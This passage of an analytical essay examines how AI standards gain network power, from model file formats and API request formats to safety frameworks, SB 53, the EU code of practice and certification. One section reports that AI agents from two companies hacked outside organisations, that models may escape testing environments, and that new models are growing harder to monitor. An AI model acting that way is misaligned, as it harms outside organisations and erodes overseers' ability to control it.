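Hugging Face probably switched formats for safety, and almost everyone else probably switched because Hugging Face did. The company changed the standard for many people at once, as Grewal expects an organised bloc to do, but unlike a bloc's members, its users had no vote.

### Conversion as compatibility

The change was also easy because adopting safetensors didn't require anyone to give up pickle. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% kept the old file beside the new one. In the numerical example of standards A and B, translation that preserved 60% of a network's value was enough to protect the smaller standard. Translation between pickle and safetensors usually preserves nearly all of that value, though it requires some extra storage.

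Keeping both files causes problems, however. Repositories containing pickle drew 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, 1.7 billion of them from repositories that also offered safetensors. Nobody can tell from these totals which file people loaded. An owner who updates one file and forgets the other offers two different models under one name. Compatibility also keeps the alternative, pickle, in use, even though pickle files can run hidden code. Pickle may survive for years, since thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

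GGUF relies on conversion even more. Developers commonly publish a model in safetensors, and people who want to run it on their own machines convert it to GGUF, as *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) does in its tests. They can do this without the original developer's help. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen team published only 54.

These conversions usually lose precision, because most people make them to shrink the model. llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks and replaces each weight *x* with a whole number:

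*q* = round((*x* − *μ*) / *s*)

Here *s* is a scale for the block and *μ* is an optional offset. To use the weight, the program calculates *sq* + *μ*. If *s* is 0.1 and *μ* is 0, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.2. Converting the file again can't recover the missing 0.034. Quantisation shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. GGUF can also hold unrounded weights, so the loss comes from quantisation, not the format.

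Some conversions fail. Safetensors accepts only numbers, so a model that depends on other Python objects in its pickle file can't be fully converted. A GGUF file of a new kind of model can't be used until someone adds support for that design to llama.cpp's code. Developers in the study by Casey and colleagues also reported converted models that crashed or performed worse, and one converted model that behaved like the original instead of the refined version.

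Using a format that few others support can severely limit which models a program can run. Levine and colleagues compared programs that run language models inside a web browser. In May 2026 WebLLM, which has its own format, could run 400 models from Hugging Face, while their own program could run all 177,691 in GGUF. *Numbat* (2026), which describes a new machine-learning framework, warns that one "that cannot read the ecosystem's files is an island". Numbat's developers designed their own format but still had to support safetensors, GGUF and pickle. Easy conversion makes developers less dependent on any single format, but a newcomer still can't ignore all the established ones.

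### The request format that rivals copied

Companies keep the weights of many of the strongest models private, so file formats don't help outsiders use them. Developers reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request over the internet and receive the model's answer. In OpenAI's Chat Completions format, a request contains the model's name and the messages so far, each labelled with its author.

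Willison notes in *Open Responses* that many other products copied this format. A provider that copies it can serve software written for OpenAI, and developers can often try that provider by changing only a web address, an access key and the model's name. The provider's reason for copying is therefore almost purely extrinsic, and would hold even if the provider thought its own format was better. Copying also makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave, so the format can gain network power while OpenAI's hold on its customers weakens.

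OpenAI can still change what its rivals need to copy. In March 2025 it released a new interface, the Responses API. Previously the developer's program ran any tools the model called and sent the whole conversation back after each step. With Responses, OpenAI's servers can do this work, which saves time when an agent takes many steps. A rival that supports only the older format can still run older software, but it can't serve programs that depend on the new features. To serve those, it must copy the layout of the requests and also provide the storage and tools behind them. Google has since launched a similar service, the Interactions API. Asimov's Addendum argues that changing provider can now mean learning a new agent library and set of tools.

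In early 2026 OpenAI and several partners introduced Open Responses, a public specification based on the Responses API. Its *Specification* defines one format for requests and answers that any provider can support. heise's *Open Responses* lists Hugging Face, Nvidia, OpenRouter and Vercel among the launch partners. OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies, so Willison expected the format to work with almost every existing model. He had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions, which more products had copied, but accepts that the newer design suits recent models better.

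The specification is open, but OpenAI designed the interface it is built on and can add features to its own service before anyone else is ready. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that competitors would have to adapt to OpenAI's approach. It adds that Google, Anthropic and Meta all handle requests differently, and none of them is a launch partner. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) called the choice of OpenAI's interface "slightly ironic, but practical", because fragmentation would be worse.

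*Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), another proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would extend the Responses API so that a request could switch automatically to another provider if the first one failed. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, not an adopted standard. The draft calls the Responses API a de facto standard, which seems premature while three of OpenAI's largest competitors use other formats. Mozilla's any-llm makes providers compatible without a common standard by translating a developer's requests into each provider's own format, but someone must update the translator whenever a provider changes its interface.

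### The merit objection

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with inferior standards. The classic example of such lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1985 to argue that an early lead can preserve a worse design. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence that the Dvorak layout was faster. Much of it came from a poorly controlled wartime study by the US Navy, and August Dvorak, who held the patent, seems to have helped run it. A more careful study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

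More generally, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can profit by arranging the switch. Its owner can give the standard away, pay the first users or supply a converter. If nobody does, the gain is probably too small to justify the move. They accept that an old choice can look poor in hindsight, but they count lock-in as a real failure only if people could have known about a better option and reached it at a reasonable cost. They think convincing examples are very rare.

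Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, makes a similar claim about open-source software. In a TechCrunch report that Asimov's Addendum quotes, he says that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control" and cites Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, as an example. Zemlin has an interest in the matter, since his foundation houses MCP and safetensors.

The fall of pickle is good evidence for the economists. A company with a reason to want a safer format built one, gave it away with a converter, and won over most newcomers within about four years. The long delay after 2011 doesn't count heavily against them, because pickle did little harm until strangers began exchanging models in large numbers. OpenAI's request format supports them less. It may well be a good design, but other providers copied it so that existing software could call their models. Zemlin's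 contrast between merit and vendor control omits the possibility that a standard dominates because many people already use it.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people end up with the best standard. Grewal could accept most of their argument, because his concern is that even a good standard can leave people who prefer another one unable to use it.

By that test, file formats leave developers fairly free. Someone who dislikes safetensors can publish in GGUF, and other people can convert the file if they want the model enough. The request format leaves developers less free, but its layout is only a small part of the reason, because a program like any-llm can translate it. No translator can supply a conversation that OpenAI has stored or a search tool that runs on OpenAI's servers, so a developer whose product depends on those may have no acceptable alternative to OpenAI, even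 if the format is good and open.

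## How voluntary rules for AI companies become binding

In Grewal's terms, a common safety rule for AI companies is a membership standard, like the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It matters once a gatekeeper makes it a condition of entering a market, getting a contract or joining a group of trusted firms. Until then, a company can ignore the rule and keep building and selling AI models, because the rule isn't needed to exchange data or connect systems. A common file format is needed for that, so a program that can't read it fails at once.

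### What remains of network power

WTO members open their markets to each other, so each new member makes joining more valuable to the next applicant. Most rules for AI companies don't have this effect. When Google signs the EU's code of practice for AI models, for example, OpenAI gains no access to Google's customers. Both companies want to sell to Europeans, who are not parties to the code.

Suppose standards A and B are worth 6 and 10 in themselves, and fellow users add nothing to their value. Every company chooses B. If a regulator then offers a benefit worth 5 to any company that adopts A, every company chooses A, by 11 to 10. The regulator's benefit explains this switch to the worse standard. Network power can produce the same outcome, but here each company would have chosen A even if no other company had.

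Companies may converge on a rule because others have adopted it, because a law compels them, or because buyers demand it. They may also follow one large market's rules everywhere because a single way of working is cheaper. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the EU's success in setting rules that companies apply worldwide. Network power, in Grewal's sense, covers only the first case, in which companies adopt a rule because others have.

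A membership standard still has some of that pull. Auditors, insurers and lawyers learn a popular framework, which makes it cheaper for the next company to use. Refusal also looks more suspicious as more companies join. Suppose one company in five has a serious safety problem, and none of those companies join. If only 10% of the sound companies join, an outsider should put the chance that a company that stays out has a hidden problem at about 22%. If 90% of them join, that chance rises to about 71%. These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on customers or officials noticing refusals and caring about them.

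### From company promises to law

In a frontier safety framework, a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about safety before release (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023). Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months.

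At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, which left eight of the 20 without one. The example of other companies was evidently not enough to make all 20 keep the promise.

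California turned much of this practice into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger companies must publish and follow a framework that covers risk thresholds, tests, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and protection of the model's weights, all of which were already familiar from company documents. The law added penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a duty to report serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

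California's SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. A developer can therefore break the law by breaking its own promise, and a developer that promises less has fewer legal obligations. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required, which OpenAI denied. Before SB 53, the dispute would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation, but now the company also risks a fine. The danger is that companies will respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

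The EU went further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code therefore retains the Seoul promise to stop, which California did not turn into a rule.

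The code's drafters did more than copy company practice. They named four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the main risks in its framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, two months after the code appeared. The timing suggests European influence, though Google DeepMind had studied manipulation for years.

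In both places, companies now comply mainly because the law requires it. The Brussels effect probably contributes too, because a developer usually tests one model and sells it everywhere, so a test required in Europe also protects people elsewhere. But much of the content of the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice came from AI companies. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI matched its safety, security and transparency work to the code as enforcement approached. If a company was already doing most of what the code requires, the size of the European market has not changed its behaviour much.

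Buyers seem to have played little part, and the clearest network effect may be among legislators. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiations brought it closer to California's. Each state that follows California's wording gives companies another reason to oppose a different version in the next state. The network is still small, with only two states, and this account extends Grewal's idea from the companies to the people who regulate them.

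### Standards that help in court and in sales

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives organisations advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued that December, specifies how an organisation should run its AI work, from assigning responsibility to correcting problems. An independent auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 but not against NIST's framework.

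Neither document binds anyone on its own, but a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives NIST's work legal weight. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, offered a similar defence and also named ISO/IEC 42001. Texas is the firmer example because Colorado later postponed its act, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a task force that was finalising changes to it.

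A legal defence rewards companies for adopting the standard but does not require them to adopt it. A company sued in Texas would value the defence even if no other company had ever used NIST's framework, so the defence's appeal is not network power. Both states also accepted equivalent frameworks. In Grewal's terms, that makes the arrangement highly compatible, and a rival framework can remain in use as long as courts recognise it.

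Courts may give standards weight even without such a statute. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, explain that a company accused of negligence can cite its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably. This evidence is not conclusive, but it gives other companies a reason to adopt the standard. Each new adopter makes the standard more widely accepted, and so a slightly better defence for the rest.

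Buyers have done more to spread ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft requires some suppliers of AI services to be certified, and Amazon Web Services and Anthropic have obtained certificates they can show customers. In 2023, California's governor told state agencies to base their guidelines for buying generative AI partly on NIST's framework. Many buyers can create a network effect by accepting the same certificate, but one powerful buyer's demand is not a network effect.

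Suppose a supplier has 50 customers, and each sends its own AI safety questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer. A certificate that takes 600 hours of work saves the supplier time once more than 30 customers accept it instead. As more suppliers obtain certificates, more customers learn what they mean and stop writing their own questionnaires. Demand for certificates can also spread down a supply chain, since ISO/IEC 42001 calls for companies to manage the risks that come from their suppliers, and asking those suppliers for a certificate is an easy way to do so.

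Among the rules for AI companies, this comes closest to Grewal's mechanism, but no single standard has become dominant. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describe companies that are unsure which ones to follow. Many of these standards cover different subjects and don't compete, and a company can comply with several frameworks, though this takes more paperwork. A certificate confirms only that a company has a process for managing AI, so buyers are wrong to treat it as proof that a model is safe.

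### What refusal has cost

Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Companies could also sign only part of the code, whereas a WTO applicant can't choose which rules to accept. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and objected particularly to the copyright rules.

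A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Meta must show by other means that it complies, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned in 2025 that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information, because its staff would know less about their methods. Signing can also count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine. For a company, refusing means some extra legal work and some lost goodwill, but it can still sell in Europe. The Act's own rules are much harder to escape, and breaking them can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

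The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels at the time as the world's top AI regulator. The Commission's first inquiries have been into OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that AI agents from the two companies had hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

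Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have been fined or to have lost market access for refusing to sign. Only four months have passed, and the Commission may have sent them questions in private. It also had an obvious reason to start with the companies whose agents had hacked other organisations. But the early record suggests that scrutiny depends more on what a company does than on whether it signed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and still faced scrutiny, which gives rivals less reason to sign.

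Meta has found it harder to stay out of voluntary arrangements in the United States. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before passing them to trusted partners. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that by late June Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, and that officials were pressing it by email. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had accepted.

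On 29 September Mark Zuckerberg signed a broader White House accord, as did Elon Musk for xAI. Its main steps are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Companies were already taking some of them.

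Zuckerberg's signature shows that Meta, which resisted a European code, has joined an American one. It doesn't prove that Meta gave in on the model reviews, which are separate from the accord. Being the last holdout may have mattered, since refusing to sign could arouse suspicion. Direct pressure from the government is at least as good an explanation, because a company planning large data centres has many reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. In Europe, Meta is less exposed to the judgement of its peers, since few people choose an app based on whether its owner signed a code of practice.

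Meta's refusal also gained it less independence than it might seem, because it had joined the Seoul commitments and published a framework, and SB 53 almost certainly covers it. A company can reject one membership standard and still face most of the same terms under another.

### Who writes the rules

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, builds directly on Grewal in her account of global governance. She argues that trade law, business regulation and internet governance increasingly share one form, a network of governments, companies and experts organised around a standard. In governance, the standard is itself the policy, unlike a keyboard layout, which people of any political view can use. Whoever controls the standard's content therefore makes policy for the whole network.

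Grewal explains how a network can gain power over its members without anyone directing it. Cohen adds that a large network increases the power of any member who does direct it, and that legal backing increases it further. Dominant members can also move negotiations to another forum when they meet resistance. When developing countries resisted stronger intellectual property rules at the WTO, US negotiators put the rules into separate trade agreements. The developing countries tried to regroup at a United Nations agency, but the richer countries followed them there. Groups with little money can't keep up with negotiations in so many places.

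The history of safety frameworks partly supports Cohen. A few leading developers wrote the first frameworks, and legislators then made the general form of those frameworks compulsory for others. But the companies did not control the result. Independent experts drafted the EU code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, and Meta's objections did not stop it. The companies that accepted SB 53's familiar contents did not choose its penalties either.

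Cohen's argument about changing forums may prove more important. At a G7 meeting in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to splinter. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the proposal self-serving but worth accepting if governments and civil society take part and the rules are enforceable. If European regulators accepted that body's standards as proof of compliance, the companies would have moved much of the decision-making to a forum where they have more influence.

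Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force's rules against money laundering as an example of a successful standard. The rules are nominally voluntary, but financial markets shun countries on the task force's blacklist. This membership standard has network power because exclusion does more harm as banks in more countries stay away. Rules for AI companies would gain the same power if firms that followed them refused to deal with firms that didn't. So far, only the demand for certificates in supply chains works in a similar way.

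Cohen also observes that a dominant network often tolerates violations by members worth keeping. She is writing about states, particularly authoritarian ones with valuable markets, but the Commission could face a similar choice. It can order a model off the European market, but that would also hurt the European businesses that use it. The Commission's threat is less credible when those businesses need the model.

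Mueller and Yoo are more hopeful about private rules. They compare voluntary standards, developed by consensus among companies, researchers and civil society, with regulation as it works in practice, and conclude that private standards are the better of two imperfect choices. Regulators know less than developers and react slowly. EU officials spent over a year on a law for single-purpose AI systems, and had to rework the draft after ChatGPT appeared. Private standards can compete, as when Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for home networks because it was faster and had a longer range.

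That example shows the limits of the comparison, because Wi-Fi's users could see that it worked better, whereas a company that adopts a strict safety standard may bear the cost while strangers get most of the benefit. Mueller and Yoo write that companies have strong incentives to adopt standards for connecting products, but that other standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, impose costs without an immediate benefit. They expect existing liability law, public anger and the threat of regulation to supply the missing incentive.

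ISO/IEC 42001 fits Mueller and Yoo's argument best, since consensus bodies developed it and it spread through contracts without a general mandate. The safety frameworks fit less well, because each company wrote its own and many Seoul signatories published theirs only after the law gave them a reason to, if at all. Still, the companies' experiments gave legislators something practical to copy, and California avoided some of the rigidity that Mueller and Yoo fear by leaving the details to developers.

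Meta's refusal is harder for them to explain. They predict that companies choosing weaker rules over more legitimate ones will risk a public backlash and then regulation. Meta faced some criticism in Europe but still rejects the code, and regulation already existed there. In the United States, the threat of regulation was weak when Meta signed the White House accord, because Trump had promised earlier that day not to limit AI development. Private standards may therefore be least effective in the United States, which relies on them most, unless states such as California continue to threaten regulation.

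Mueller and Yoo also take the danger of industry control seriously. In a standards body where civil society groups make up 15% of participants, the rest can declare a consensus even if most of those groups object, provided they have made a real effort to address the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each category of participant, which would give civil society a veto. The White House accord had no such safeguard, since its signatories were the president and six technology executives.
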